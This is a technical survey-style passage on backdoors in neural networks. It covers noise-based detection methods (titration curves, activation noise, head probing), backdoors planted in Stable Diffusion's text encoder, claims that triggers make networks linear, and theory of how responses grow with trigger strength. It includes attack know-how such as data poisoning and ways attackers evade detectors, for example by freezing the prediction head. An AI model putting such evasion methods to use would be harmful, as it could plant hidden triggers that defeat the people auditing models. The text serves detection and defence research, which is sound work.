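For the two-unit network from the start, the gradient at (2, 1) is (5, −2), so noise with σ = 0.1 should move the output by about 0.54. This estimate is almost exact because noise this weak hardly ever reaches the nearest region boundary, 0.71 away. With σ = 2, the noise often switches units off, and the average output rises by about 2.4, although the formula predicts no change in the mean.

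Erichson and colleagues compared the formulas with the logits of CIFAR-10 networks over 1,000 noise draws. The predictions held for small σ but failed at larger σ. With 1,000 draws, the sampling error of the mean is about 3% of the standard deviation, so a smaller drift could go unnoticed.

Drift in the logit's mean under noise indicates nonlinearity. Every noise pattern is as likely as its mirror image, and the linear parts of the two responses cancel, so any drift must come from the nonlinear part. In a smooth network, the drift for small σ is approximately σ²/2 times the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to each input. It grows with the square of σ, while the predicted standard deviation grows in proportion to σ. For f(x) = x + 5x² at x = 0, the drift is 5σ², which is 5% of the predicted standard deviation at σ = 0.01 and 50% at σ = 0.1.

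### The target class as a sink

Adding noise to images shifts a backdoored network's predictions toward the target class, which Erichson and colleagues describe as a sink. They infer that this effect is strictly nonlinear, because a linear response would leave the mean of every logit unchanged.

Suppose the image's own class leads the target by m in the logits, and let d be the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. Under the linear prediction, the lead after adding noise has mean m and standard deviation σd. The target overtakes with probability Φ(−m/(σd)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a lead of 6, this probability is 2% when σd is 3, 31% when it is 12 and 46% when it is 60. It never reaches 50%, however strong the noise. If the network assigns most noisy copies of an image to one class other than the original, the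 linear prediction has failed for that image.

A unit that is off on clean images can produce such a drift, even though a linear approximation predicts no change in its output. For example, a ReLU unit that raises the target's logit might have a pre-activation of −2 on a clean image. Noise can switch the unit on but cannot push its output below zero, so the average output can only rise.

| Standard deviation of the noise in the pre-activation | Average output | Share of draws with the unit on |
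|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.791 | 30.9% |

Noise would probably not activate a unit tuned closely to the trigger, though. The white 3 by 3 patch described earlier is a shift of length 5.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 gray levels, or 0.39 on that scale, typically has a component of only 0.39 along the patch's direction, less than 8% of the trigger's length. So noise that sends images to the target probably doesn't do so by imitating the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, suggest a broader cause, which is that planting a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target.

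### Titration curves

In chemistry, titration means adding a reagent in measured steps until the solution changes. Erichson and colleagues do the same with noise. Their titration score at noise level σ is

number of noisy images classified with high confidence / number of noisy images,

where high confidence means that the largest class probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Plotting the score against σ gives a titration curve. Computing it takes only forward passes through the network, and Erichson and colleagues report that detection takes seconds, compared with hours for earlier methods.

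The score typically rises gradually in clean networks and steeply in backdoored ones. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) reproduces the curves and points out exceptions. In one comparison the backdoored network's score does not rise steeply, and in two the clean network's score does not rise gradually.

A linear classifier can also produce a rising curve, so the rise by itself isn't evidence of nonlinearity. For example, if a linear classifier has two classes and an image's class leads by 1 in the logits, a confidence threshold of 95% requires a lead of 2.94. When the noise changes the lead with a standard deviation of 1, about 3% of noisy copies pass the threshold. The share is 77% at a standard deviation of 10 and 98% at 100, because strong noise makes the logits differ widely, which saturates the softmax. But under strong noise the confident predictions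 are split almost evenly between the two classes, so their distribution across classes is better evidence of a backdoor than the height of the curve.

The detection experiments used noise levels from 3 to 100, with either a 3 by 3 patch or a watermark as the trigger. Even if the noise levels are measured in single brightness steps, the weakest noise is about ten times as long as the longest median departure scale that Szymkowiak and colleagues found along random directions at a 10% tolerance. The comparison is rough because their encoders worked on larger images, but it suggests that the titration method works mostly outside the linear regime. The method needs the expansion only to describe how a network would respond if noise favoured no class.

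Erichson and colleagues also map the network's gradient at noisy inputs. A map at the clean image would not show the pixels that feed the unit in the table, because the unit is off there. With noise, the unit's average slope equals the share of draws in which it is on, so at a standard deviation of 2 its slope averages 0.159 and the pixels appear on the map. More generally, averaging the gradient over the noise gives the gradient of the network's average output under noise. This average gradient describes how the network behaves over the range of the noise, where a linear prediction from the clean image may already have failed.

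### Noise on the activations

Noise can also enter the network after the input. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, keep the image and the weights fixed and add noise after every activation function, so that layer ℓ outputs

φ(pre-activation) + σξ,

with fresh Gaussian noise ξ at each layer. They run each image through the network 1,000 times, or 100 times for ImageNet, and record how often each class wins.

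The case against input noise depends partly on the first-order expansion. To first order, a small input shift can move a layer's activations only in the directions that the layer's Jacobian can produce, which often span a small part of the activation space. Noise added directly to the activations can move them in any direction. This argument applies only to small shifts, because a larger input shift can move the activations outside the Jacobian's directions.

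For large noise, Ren and colleagues prove a different kind of proportionality. For a fixed draw of the noise, the logits of a ReLU network are

σu + e,

where u depends on the weights and the noise but not on the image, and e stays within a fixed bound however large σ becomes. The proof uses the fact that ReLU(σa) = σReLU(a) for positive σ, and that adding d to σa changes the ReLU's output by at most the size of d. Applying this layer by layer keeps the leftover term bounded. If e can change each logit by at most 10 and the leading class in u is ahead by 0.5, the same class wins for every image once σ exceeds 40.

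When σ is very large, doubling it along a fixed noise direction therefore nearly doubles the logits, even though the expansion around the image no longer approximates them. The slope u is unrelated to the Jacobian at the image, and reversing the noise does not reverse the response.

Ren and colleagues tested five attacks (BadNets, Blended, a physical-world attack, an input-aware attack and LIRA) on three combinations of architecture and dataset, using the default settings of a backdoor toolbox. Some of the triggers vary with the image, so the tests cover more than a single fixed shift. In clean networks, strong activation noise spread the predictions over many classes. In backdoored networks, the vast majority of runs ended in the target class. The normalised entropy of the predictions, which is 0 when every run predicts the same class and 1 when all classes are equally common, was close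 to zero.

A linear network could not behave this way, because the 50% limit for the target holds for any symmetric noise. The input noise does not favor any class, so the preference must arise as the activation functions turn zero-mean noise into signals with a nonzero mean. Ren and colleagues also injected noise after one ReLU layer at a time in ten ResNet-18s. Predictions were more dispersed when the noise entered at deeper layers, though they still concentrated on the target in backdoored networks. Greater dispersion would be expected because the noise has fewer nonlinear layers left to pass through.

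The transition to the target does not depend on ReLU's exact shape. On CIFAR-10, backdoored networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU all switched sharply to near-certain prediction of the target as the activation noise increased. The proof extends to leaky ReLU because multiplying its input by a positive σ multiplies its output by σ, as with ReLU, and to GELU because it never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. The proof would give a weaker result for tanh, whose outputs are bounded. Strong noise would be much larger than those outputs, so the logits would depend mainly on the noise added after the last hidden layer and the weights that follow it, and a backdoor in earlier layers could have little effect on them.

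Architecture matters more. In a family of convolutional networks with the BadNets backdoor, the predictions of deeper networks concentrated more strongly on the target class. In backdoored DeiT transformers, predictions first moved toward the target class and then partly dispersed as the noise grew. A defender who used only the strongest noise might therefore miss a backdoor in a transformer.

*BAN* (2024) also adds noise to neurons, but searches for noise that activates a possible backdoor. Its premise is that noise on backdoor neurons pushes predictions toward the target class, while noise on benign neurons spreads errors evenly across classes. Noise found by search need not be symmetric, so errors concentrated in one class would not by themselves show that the response is nonlinear. Ren and colleagues can make that inference because the noise in their experiments is random.

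Ren and colleagues' results for input noise conflict with those of Erichson and colleagues. In ten backdoored ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, strong input noise made the predictions independent of the image but did not concentrate them on the target. Ren and colleagues clip the noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1, which limits how far the noise can move an image and may explain part of the difference. The datasets and attacks also differ. In separate tests on Inception networks, input noise tended to send the predictions to one dominant class. If a clean network did this with high confidence, its titration curve would also rise steeply, so it seems risky to treat a steep curve as proof of a backdoor without checking several clean networks of the same kind.

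### Random probes for the last layers

Yu and colleagues feed random vectors directly into the prediction head, the last layers of the network, which turn features into logits. They then measure the average probability of each class or a similar statistic. If the value for one class exceeds a threshold, their detector, HTell, reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

Many classification heads are a single linear layer, z = Wh + b, where h is the feature vector and z the logits. A trigger that changes the features by δ therefore changes the logits by exactly Wδ, even if the earlier layers produced δ from the trigger in a very nonlinear way.

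A backdoor can also have a detectable effect on a linear part of the network. For heads that receive only non-negative features, HTell draws each entry of the probe uniformly between 0 and 1. The average logit of a class is then half the sum of its weights, plus its bias, so a class with unusually large weights or a large bias stands out. Because these probes are not symmetric around zero, one class can have the highest logit on more than half of them without any nonlinearity.

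In tests on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoors with a false alarm rate of 2.11%, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per network. On a smaller benchmark, HTell found 98.96% of the backdoors, while a detector that examines only the average weights in the final layer found 57.78%. Backdoors change the head differently from attack to attack, and Yu and colleagues attribute HTell's advantage to measuring the combined effect.

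The full benchmark covers 21 attacks, including patches, blended images, warped images, sample-specific triggers and direct changes to the weights. All-to-all attacks, which send each original class to a different target, and clean-label attacks, which leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged, may not produce a single dominant class. For these, Yu and colleagues instead compare the whole profile of responses with the average profile of clean networks, which can detect a backdoor but not identify its target classes.

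The detector also needs a set of clean and backdoored networks for calibration. An attacker can evade it by keeping the head unchanged. When Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its head and then planted the backdoor in the earlier layers, HTell's detection rate dropped to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Moving the probes back to the preceding block raised the rates to 92.1% and 89.3%. From there the probes pass through nonlinear layers again, so the exact linear account no longer applies.

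### Backdoored text encoders

The expansion plays a more central part in work on text-to-image models. These models use a text encoder to turn a prompt into an embedding, which then guides the generation of the image. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, ask whether planting a backdoor in the encoder also affects prompts that do not contain the trigger. They define the drift of a prompt x as the difference between its two embeddings,

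Δf(x) = f_backdoored(x) − f_clean(x),

and expand it around an anchor prompt x₀:

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J_Δ(x₀)δ.

Here J_Δ is the Jacobian of the backdoored encoder minus that of the clean one, and δ is the shift from the anchor to a prompt with a similar meaning. The expansion describes how the backdoor has changed the encoder around its target concept and does not include the trigger.

Chen and Zhu's main case is Rickrolling, an attack that fine-tunes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 so that a trigger token produces a chosen style or object. For the black-and-white style, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style to make 120 prompts, such as "a grayscale photo of a cat". They also made 120 control prompts with neutral descriptions. They explored the neighbourhood of an anchor by keeping the subject and swapping the style description.

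For each neighbour xᵢ, they measured the local sensitivity as

‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / ‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖,

with a small constant in the denominator, and averaged over the neighbours. If the backdoor had doubled the encoder's response to every swap, the ratio would be 1. They also calculated how much of the variation in drift lies in its two strongest directions, using the squared singular values. With singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, for example, the two strongest directions hold 13/15, or 87%, of the variation.

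Both measures were higher around black-and-white prompts than around the controls. Chen and Zhu conclude that the backdoor causes a low-rank distortion, which acts mainly along a few directions, and raises the encoder's sensitivity near the target. In a separate analysis of the encoder's layers, the changes for the black-and-white style were also concentrated in a few directions, while those for a backdoor targeting dogs were spread over more.

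These measurements only approximate a Jacobian. Replacing one word with another changes the input by a fixed amount, and the procedure doesn't try smaller changes to see whether the drift shrinks in proportion. The sensitivity ratio therefore includes the remainder along with the linear term. The clean encoder may also barely separate "black and white photo" from "black-and-white photo", since they are nearly the same phrase, whereas the neutral set includes more distinct descriptions such as "portrait photo" and "studio photo". That could make the ratio's denominator smaller, which would raise the ratio even if the backdoor's drift varied by the same amount. With only six descriptions to swap, some concentration in a few directions is also likely, so the evidence for a low-rank distortion is mainly the difference from the controls.

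The finding that embeddings drift for prompts without the trigger is firmer, because it does not depend on the expansion. Chen and Zhu scored drift as one minus the cosine between the clean and backdoored embeddings. When the target was a black-and-white style, the average score for prompts related to it was 9.43 times that of the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry style and 1.50 for dogs. Generated images also matched black-and-white prompts significantly less well, relative to controls (p < 0.001), but there was no significant difference for dogs (p = 0.83).

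The effect on ordinary prompts depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. With Textual Inversion, which trains only the embedding of a placeholder token, the match between most images and prompts hardly changed. Chen and Zhu also found drift near the target with Nightshade, which poisons training images for a particular concept, and with an attack on an image encoder. One could test their Jacobian account more directly by adding a small vector to the token embeddings, varying its length continuously, and measuring how far the change in drift stays proportional to that length.

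## Claims that a trigger makes the network behave linearly

Researchers who use noise tests look for a backdoor where the linear prediction fails, while others argue that a trigger makes a network more linear. In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Zhai and colleagues conclude that linearity is the main cause of backdoors, and they base a defence called NONE (from "non-linearity") on that conclusion. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measure linearity with a score and relate it to the success of defences. Researchers use "linear" for three different properties, so these claims conflict less with the noise results than they seem to.

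### Three meanings of "linear"

One is the property discussed so far, linearity in the input near x, where the response to a shift δ stays close to J(x)δ.

"Linear" can also describe the shape of a decision region, which is the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class. A region is linear if it is flat or has a flat boundary.

Finally, a network can be linear in its weights. If θ stands for all the weights and biases and θ₀ for their starting values, then

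f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇θf(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is also a first-order Taylor expansion, but the weights change and the input stays fixed. Neural tangent kernel theory uses it to describe how very wide networks train.

A function can have one of these properties without the others. The function θx² is exactly linear in θ, but with θ = 2, moving x from 1 to 2 raises the output by 6, while the linear prediction from the slope at x = 1 is 4. A sigmoid applied to a weighted sum has a flat boundary where the sum is zero, but raising the sum from 0 to 4 increases the output by only 48% of the linear prediction. The function |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 is linear near every point off the axes, but its boundary, where it equals zero, is a diamond.

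Zhang and colleagues use linearity in the weights to explain why a backdoor survives training. Networks usually learn a backdoor within a few passes through the data and the ordinary task more slowly. If the later weight changes are perpendicular to ∇θf at the triggered inputs, the last term of the expansion is zero, so the outputs for those inputs stay the same. This argument concerns forgetting and doesn't constrain how the network responds to an input shift. The condition also holds only roughly, since the measured angle between the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task ranged from 43 to 79 degrees at the end of training.

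Seddik and Seddik use "linear regime" for a model that does not learn its features. They show that a quadratic unit with a frozen random direction behaves almost like a linear classifier when there are many inputs. The direction is then nearly perpendicular to the trigger, so the unit barely detects it. This linearity comes from the frozen features, so the result does not apply to networks that learn to detect a trigger.

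### The set of stamped images

Wang and colleagues begin with the formula for stamping a trigger on an image:

x̃ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙t.

The mask m is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, t is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Let A be the diagonal matrix with m on its diagonal, and let b = At. Multiplying by A keeps only the pixels under the mask. Stamping sets those pixels to the pattern, so the stamped image x̃ satisfies Ax̃ = b for every original image x. Any image with Ax = b already has the trigger, so stamping it changes nothing. The stamped images are therefore exactly the set {x : Ax = b}.

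Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. Their theorem states that it is the only backdoor region if the attack is complete, meaning it works on every input, and precise, meaning no other trigger works. In their example, inputs have three coordinates and the trigger fixes one of them, so the stamped inputs form a plane.

A trigger produces a hyperplane only if it fixes a single value. A hyperplane in n dimensions is defined by one equation and has n − 1 dimensions. The set {Ax = b} has one equation for each value under the mask, so a trigger that fixes k values leaves n − k dimensions. A 3 by 3 patch on a 32 by 32 colour image fixes 27 of the 3,072 values and leaves 3,045 dimensions. One of the triggers that Wang and colleagues tested, a single pixel on a grayscale digit, does produce a hyperplane.

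The set {Ax = b} exists for any network, even an untrained one, because the stamping formula does not involve f. A successful backdoor means only that the network assigns the target class to the images in this set. The logits can vary across the set in any nonlinear way, as long as the target's logit stays highest.

The flat shape of the set also places no constraint on the Jacobian at clean inputs. Suppose an input has two values, the trigger sets x₂ to 1, and the target leads the only other class by

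10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.9) − 0.5.

With the trigger, the lead is always 0.5, so the attack succeeds on every input, and the triggered inputs lie on a straight line. If x₂ is below 0.9 on all clean inputs, the gradient at those inputs is zero, so the linear prediction is that the trigger has no effect.

The theorem's two conditions, completeness and precision, also conflict. A patch plus one extra fixed pixel counts as a different trigger, but it still puts the image in {Ax = b}. If the original attack is complete, the larger trigger works too, so the original is not precise. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a trigger that covers the entire image. Continuity causes a similar problem. In the two-value example, setting x₂ to 0.97 also produces the target.

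Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real backdoors meet these conditions only approximately. They trained small five-layer networks on two-dimensional data with a trigger that set one coordinate to 0.6. As the share of poisoned training data rose from 7.5% to 15%, the backdoor region came closer to the ideal line. A trigger in two dimensions can fix only one value without replacing the whole input, so this experiment could not test larger triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) starts from a looser description of a backdoor as a region of feature space that many different changes to an image can reach.

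### Triggered inputs on one piece of ReLU

To explain how networks learn flat regions, Wang and colleagues argue that triggers push a layer's ReLU units onto the positive side, where the layer is exactly linear.

The evidence comes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a method that confines the backdoor to known units. These units had positive pre-activations when the trigger was present but did not show this pattern on clean images. A clean network did not show it on either kind of image. Activations were also much higher on triggered images in two other architectures and in several other layers.

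These results are evidence that the units respond linearly to differences among triggered images. They also imply that the units respond nonlinearly to the step from a clean image to a triggered one. Suppose a unit has a pre-activation of −2 on a clean image and 5 on the triggered version. The trigger moves the unit onto a linear piece with a different slope, so the linear prediction from the clean image misses the change, as with the switched-off units described earlier. Starting from the triggered image, the unit responds in exact proportion to any shift that lowers its pre-activation by less than 5.

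If the network were linear between clean and triggered images, its gradient at a clean image would reveal the trigger. *AEVA* (2021) proves a similar result for a linear model with a squared-error loss. As the number of backdoored training examples grows, an adversarial shift computed for the model concentrates entirely on the trigger's pixels.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives a related bound for logistic regression. With many poisoned examples, the bound approaches 0.38, so the part of the adversarial shift along the trigger's direction is at least 38% as long as the whole shift. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the figure is typically below 2%. A method relying on the gradient at a clean image would miss the ReLU unit in the previous example.

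### How NONE works and what its results support

NONE alternates between training a network and repairing it. After a round of training, it ranks the units in each layer by how often their activations are positive and marks the highest-ranked ones as compromised. For these units, it splits the activations into a low and a high cluster and treats the low cluster as normal. It then removes training images whose activations lie far outside the normal range, resets the marked units (by default, 3% of each layer) to fresh initial weights, and continues training.

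In the main tests, NONE reduced the average attack success rate (the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class) from 93.34% to 1.91%. With four other defences, the average was between 30% and 69%. Applying NONE to data without a backdoor lowered accuracy by an average of 2.33 percentage points.

NONE also works against triggers that the theorem does not cover. A blended trigger mixes a pattern into the image at partial strength, so the mask's entries lie between 0 and 1 and Ax̃ still depends on the original image. WaNet warps the image and has no fixed pattern. NONE reduced the attack success rate from 99.86% to 0.93% for a blended trigger and from 96.71% to 0.69% for WaNet. The set {Ax = b} therefore seems unnecessary for the defence.

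A simpler explanation is that poisoned images cause unusually high activations. In tests with two attacks on CIFAR-10, NONE found more than 98% of the poisoned images, and more than 98% of the images it removed were poisoned. Removing nearly all the poisoned data would weaken a backdoor whether or not the network was linear.

Wang and colleagues also point to DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of individual examples and adds noise to the gradients. On their two-dimensional data, it produced more complicated decision regions and broke up the flat backdoor region. This protection did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 trained with DP-SGD still assigned 99.99% of triggered images to the target class, while its accuracy on clean images fell to 52.29%. The result is not a clean test of the theory, because the ResNet's decision regions may not have been curved in the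 same way.

NONE fails against large triggers. On 32 by 32 images, the attack's success rate after the defence was 1.07% with a 3 by 3 patch, 32.27% with a 15 by 15 patch and 99.82% with a 20 by 20 patch. NONE also performed poorly when the attacker controlled training and kept the activations on clean and triggered images similar. In that case, it only reduced success rates from at least 99.9% to between 68% and 95%. A backdoor can therefore work well without the large activation differences that NONE is designed to detect.

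### Large pre-activations under other activation functions

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a trigger leads to large pre-activations, which usually lie where the activation function is linear. Whether they lie there depends on the function. The table gives the slopes of four smooth functions at a moderate and a large pre-activation.

| Activation function | Slope at 0 | Slope at 4 | For large positive pre-activations |
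|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ) | 0.50 | 0.98 | Rises with slope close to 1 |
| Tanhshrink, z − tanh(z) | 0 | 0.999 | Rises with slope close to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.018 | Levels off at 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1 | 0.001 | Levels off at 1 |

A ReLU unit that a trigger has pushed far above zero responds in exact proportion to further shifts, and a softplus unit responds almost in proportion. From a pre-activation of 4, softplus stays within 2% of its linear prediction for an upward shift of any size. A sigmoid or tanh unit pushed equally far above zero is saturated, so its linear prediction soon fails whether the shift is up or down.

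Wang and colleagues tested the defence NONE on ResNet-18s with five activation functions. Before the defence, every attack succeeded on at least 99.76% of triggered images. Afterwards, the success rate was 1.07% with ReLU, 1.24% with leaky ReLU, 1.46% with ELU, 2.07% with softplus and 5.11% with Tanhshrink. ELU matches ReLU for positive pre-activations but curves smoothly toward −1 for negative ones. The researchers suspect that the defence still works with curved functions because well-trained networks operate in highly linear regions.

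But all five functions approach a straight line with slope 1 for large positive pre-activations, so their shape alone could explain the result. The same applies to two other networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, which had linearity scores of 0.98 with Tanhshrink and 0.99 with softplus. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units would be a better test, because a trigger that caused large pre-activations would saturate those units.

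### How Zhang and colleagues compute the linearity score

The linearity score describes the part of a network that carries the backdoor. To find it, Zhang and colleagues run triggered images through the network and rate the units in each layer using Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors. They call the top 3% the compromised sub-network. For convolutional layers, which compute each feature at many positions in the image, they keep only each feature's largest activation.

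They then add Gaussian noise to the sub-network's inputs, record how each layer's inputs and outputs fluctuate, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output fluctuations from the input fluctuations. The score is the regression's R², the share of the variation in the outputs that it explains. A score of 1 means a perfect fit.

The table gives the scores for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with the results of two defences. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger for each class and flags a network if its anomaly index exceeds 2. Fine-pruning removes units suspected of carrying the backdoor, then retrains the network.

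| Attack | Kind of trigger | Linearity score | Neural Cleanse index | Attack success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | None | 0.47 | 1.53 | n/a |
| BadNets | Patch | 0.99 | 7.77 | 1.5% |
| TrojanNN | Patch | 1.00 | 3.63 | 1.9% |
| Dynamic | Patch | 0.99 | 3.74 | 0.4% |
| Input-aware | Patch that varies with the image | 0.99 | 1.56 | 1.5% |
| Blend | Blended pattern | 1.00 | 5.67 | 5.9% |
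| Invisible | Faint noise | 1.00 | 5.88 | 0.0% |
| Lira | Faint noise | 1.00 | 2.85 | 60.4% |
| Reflection | Blended reflection | 0.88 | 1.80 | 99.9% |
| Instagram | Colour filter | 0.82 | 1.33 | 0.6% |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.9% |
| DFST | Image filter | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.1% |
| SIG | Blended stripes | 0.77 | 0.97 | 79.1% |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 0.68 | 1.61 | 91.3% |

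### Linearity scores and the success of defences

Neural Cleanse flagged six of the seven backdoors with linearity scores above 0.9 and none of the six with lower scores. The pattern was weaker on GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset, where Neural Cleanse flagged six of the same seven attacks and three of the other six. The grouping uses linearity scores from CIFAR-10, so some attacks might belong in a different group on GTSRB.

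The results of fine-pruning tracked the score less closely. Lira scored 1.00 but still succeeded on 60.4% of images after fine-pruning, while WaNet scored 0.82 and fell to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues expect defences that remove backdoors to depend mainly on the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients, with larger angles making removal easier. The angle doesn't explain this difference either, because Lira was harder to remove despite having the larger angle (73 degrees, compared with 65 for WaNet).

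Activation clustering looks for poisoned training images by grouping their internal features. On CIFAR-10, it found nearly all the poisoned images for six of the seven high-scoring attacks, but also for four of the six others. It found none for Dynamic, which scored 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues also tested weight analysis, in which a classifier learns to recognise backdoored networks from their raw weights. For each of three attacks, they trained 30 backdoored and 30 clean networks. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random backdoored network a higher backdoor score than a random clean one. Chance is 0.5. The AUC was 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet.

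WaNet had both the lowest linearity score and the lowest AUC, as predicted. But Blend had a clearly lower AUC than the patch attack, even though its linearity score was slightly higher. Three attacks are too few to separate the effect of linearity from other differences, such as how strongly each attack changes particular weights.

### What a high score measures

The way Zhang and colleagues select units probably raises the score. For a single ReLU unit under Gaussian noise, R² depends only on the pre-activation's distance from zero divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

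| Pre-activation, in standard deviations of the noise | R² of a linear fit |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.99 |

Picking the units with the highest activations on triggered images will therefore tend to select units with high scores. The clean network's 0.47 is a useful comparison only if its units were selected in a similar way. The trigger may not activate any units strongly in a clean network, so the lower score could reflect weaker activation rather than a difference in how the whole network responds.

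The linearity score also depends on the size of the noise. In the table, a unit with a pre-activation of 2 scores 0.99 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.8 when the standard deviation is 10. The score's definition does not specify this size, so we cannot infer from a score of 0.99 the range of shifts over which the response is linear.

A high R² doesn't show that the Jacobian predicts the response, because the regression slope is fitted to the data. Rounding a number to the nearest integer has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the Jacobian predicts no change. Yet under noise with a standard deviation of 10, a straight line explains more than 99.9% of the variation in the rounded number. Testing the first-order expansion requires comparing the output fluctuations with J(x)δ rather than with the best-fitting line.

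The score can also change when the trigger stays the same. WaNet scored 0.82 with its original training procedure, but between 0.91 and 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues left out its special training and varied the share of poisoned data or the confidence of the target label. Neural Cleanse missed the original network but flagged all of the later ones, which fits the idea that more linear backdoors are easier to detect. The 0.82 score is therefore specific to WaNet's original training procedure and doesn't apply to warping triggers in general.

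For other variants, the score did not predict detection. A WaNet network trained to keep its weights close to those of a clean network scored 0.93, but Neural Cleanse missed it, with an index of 1.90. A patch backdoor trained to keep its activations close to those of a clean network scored only 0.84, and Neural Cleanse flagged it with an index of 2.33.

A backdoor also does not need a high score to succeed. One Blend variant scored 0.66 and still worked on 99.93% of triggered images. Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that a backdoor with a success rate near 100% has a hyperplane that captures its behaviour. They cite the measured scores in their proof as evidence that the sub-network is highly linear, so the scores are not independent confirmation of the proposition.

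### Nearly linear final layers

A more limited claim concerns only the last part of a network. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared backdoor attacks on networks whose users keep a pretrained feature extractor and attach their own classifier. The choice of classifier made little difference to some attacks. BadNets succeeded on 72.4% of images with a single final layer, 72.2% with two layers and 66.0% with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Two stronger attacks succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with every classifier.

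Pang and colleagues suggest that this happens because such classifiers are pseudo-linear, meaning that the difference between two classes' average outputs is proportional to the difference between their average features. A trigger that moves an image's features toward the target class would then also move the output toward it. They argue that most final classifiers are simple enough to have this property, partly because complex ones are hard to train on limited data.

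Pseudo-linearity is weaker than the exact proportionality of a single linear layer, because it concerns class averages rather than the response to a small shift at one input. For example, the random forest's output is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero at almost every feature vector and a linear approximation gives no change. But BadNets still succeeded against it on about two thirds of the images.

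## How the response grows with trigger strength

If a model responds in proportion to its trigger, doubling the trigger's strength doubles the response. A tester can show the same trained model a stronger trigger, or train a new model on the stronger trigger and test it with that. Only the first test measures a fixed model's response to an input shift, because retraining also changes the function f. Two theories from 2026 solve simple models of backdoors exactly, and in both, the two tests give very different results.

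### A ceiling set by the training labels

Seddik and Seddik study two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose inputs form Gaussian clusters with opposite means. The attacker takes a fraction π of the +1 class, adds the trigger αv to those inputs and changes their labels to −1. This creates a third cluster, a distance α from the clean +1 cluster. Least squares then fits a model with one output, f(x), to all three clusters, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. Their main theoretical results assume that the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so the trigger doesn't affect the output of a model trained on clean data.

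In the simplest case, the model learns no features and is just w·x + c. Its response to the trigger is α(w·v). While πα² is small, training on the poisoned data gives w a component along v whose size is proportional to πα. The trigger at test has the same strength α as in training, so the size of the response is proportional to

πα × α = πα².

Doubling the trigger strength α quadruples the response, even though the model is exactly linear in its input. The response is proportional to α² because one factor of α comes from training and the other from the test.

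The growth then slows. If α is measured in standard deviations of the noise along the trigger, and π is small, the response is proportional to

πα² / (πα² + 2).

The response reaches half its ceiling when πα² = 2. The labels set this ceiling, because least squares fits the output to the label. Once the average output for triggered inputs is close to −1, a larger response would increase the training error. The model has no activation function, so saturated units don't cause any of this slowing.

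### How a learned quadratic feature changes the growth

The second version of the model adds a quadratic term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

Seddik and Seddik represent feature learning by pointing the feature direction u along the trigger, adjusted for the shape of the noise. Least squares sets β to zero on clean data, but poisoned data makes it negative, with a size that is at first proportional to πα². A triggered input has a feature value of about α, which the model squares, so the quadratic term contributes a response proportional to πα⁴. When this term dominates and the response is far below its ceiling, doubling the trigger strength α multiplies the response by 16.

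The table shows the average fall in the output when the trigger is added, calculated from the paper's exact formulas. In this case, the attacker poisons 1% of the +1 class, and each class mean lies 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. Clean +1 inputs have an average output of about 0.69, so a fall of 1.69 takes their average to the target label of −1.

| Strength in training and at test | Response without feature learning | Response with the quadratic feature |
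|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.644 |
| 8 | 0.407 | 1.461 |
| 16 | 0.945 | 1.654 |
| 32 | 1.412 | 1.682 |

Both columns approach the same ceiling, but the quadratic feature nears it at a much lower strength. The factor of 16 does not appear in the table because the linear term still matters at strengths of 1 and 2, and the ceiling is already slowing growth by a strength of 8. If the attacker poisoned only one in a million examples of the class, doubling the strength from 5 to 10 would multiply the response by about 15.

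Even at the ceiling, about 1.5% of triggered inputs in this example keep their original class, because the ceiling applies to the average output and individual outputs vary with noise in the direction that separates the classes.

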